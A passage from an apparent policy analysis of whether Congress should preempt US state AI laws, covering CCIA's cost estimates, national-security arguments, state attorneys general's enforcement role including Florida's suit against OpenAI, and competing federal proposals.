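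CCIA's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster AI adoption.

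These numbers are not much use for frontier safety because they cover state AI laws of every kind, from hiring tools to deepfakes. The frontier laws are few, and their transparency rules are substantially identical. Small businesses also do not train models with 10^26 operations. The patchwork argument is much stronger for companies that deploy AI, but most of the federal clauses would leave those companies under state law.

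National security is the strongest argument for federal preemption. A biological weapon made in Ohio would threaten people in every state, and judging whether a model could help make one often requires classified knowledge. Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that serious regulation of these risks will have to come from the federal government, which has far more expertise and money than any state. He doubts that Illinois can run its audit program well. SB 315 gives no agency express power to write rules, and developers pay their auditors, who may therefore compete to be the least demanding. Fiefia, who defends state authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, would also leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

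### The argument for state power

The simplest argument for the states is that they have acted and Congress has not. In May 2025, forty attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject the moratorium, arguing that it would remove protections against known harms without replacing them. The federal bills also borrow a good deal from the states. According to Bullock, the June draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Congress would not have had SB 53 to copy if the moratorium had passed a year earlier.

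Bullock worries more about the laws a freeze would prevent than about the existing ones. He sees the three frontier laws as a foundation and expects states to pass stronger ones from 2027 to 2029 as the dangers become harder to deny. Preemption could lock in a framework written for 2026 while models keep improving. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December panel. In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers had written that technology companies would use such a clause to challenge many kinds of state measures in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turns a floor into "a federal ceiling".

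States can also act when federal officials choose not to enforce the law. This matters more now that the President can dismiss the leaders of most regulatory agencies, because a developer the White House favors might face no federal enforcement, while the fifty state attorneys general do not answer to the President. Florida, a Republican state, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026, alleging that they knowingly released an unsafe product. In September its attorney general asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. If a court granted such an order under general law, a state would have obtained something close to the hold, which no federal agency can clearly impose. The savings clauses in the recent federal bills would probably allow the suit because they protect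 generally applicable laws.

The same independence can be dangerous. An ambitious attorney general can sue a famous company to attract attention, and a state judge deciding whether OpenAI may develop a model would have less expertise than the federal testing center. These risks are a good argument for a federal power to stop dangerous models, but they support preemption only if Congress creates that power.

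Bullock proposes that Congress replace state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incidents with stronger federal ones and leave everything else alone. Section 9 is fairly close to this proposal in the subjects it covers, but not in how it treats smaller developers. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve any real clashes.

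The elections have helped the states on both arguments. Besides winning Congress, Democrats flipped six governorships and gained the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio, according to Lau and colleagues. If Trahan's floor became law, industry would take on federal duties without getting the single rulebook it wanted in exchange.
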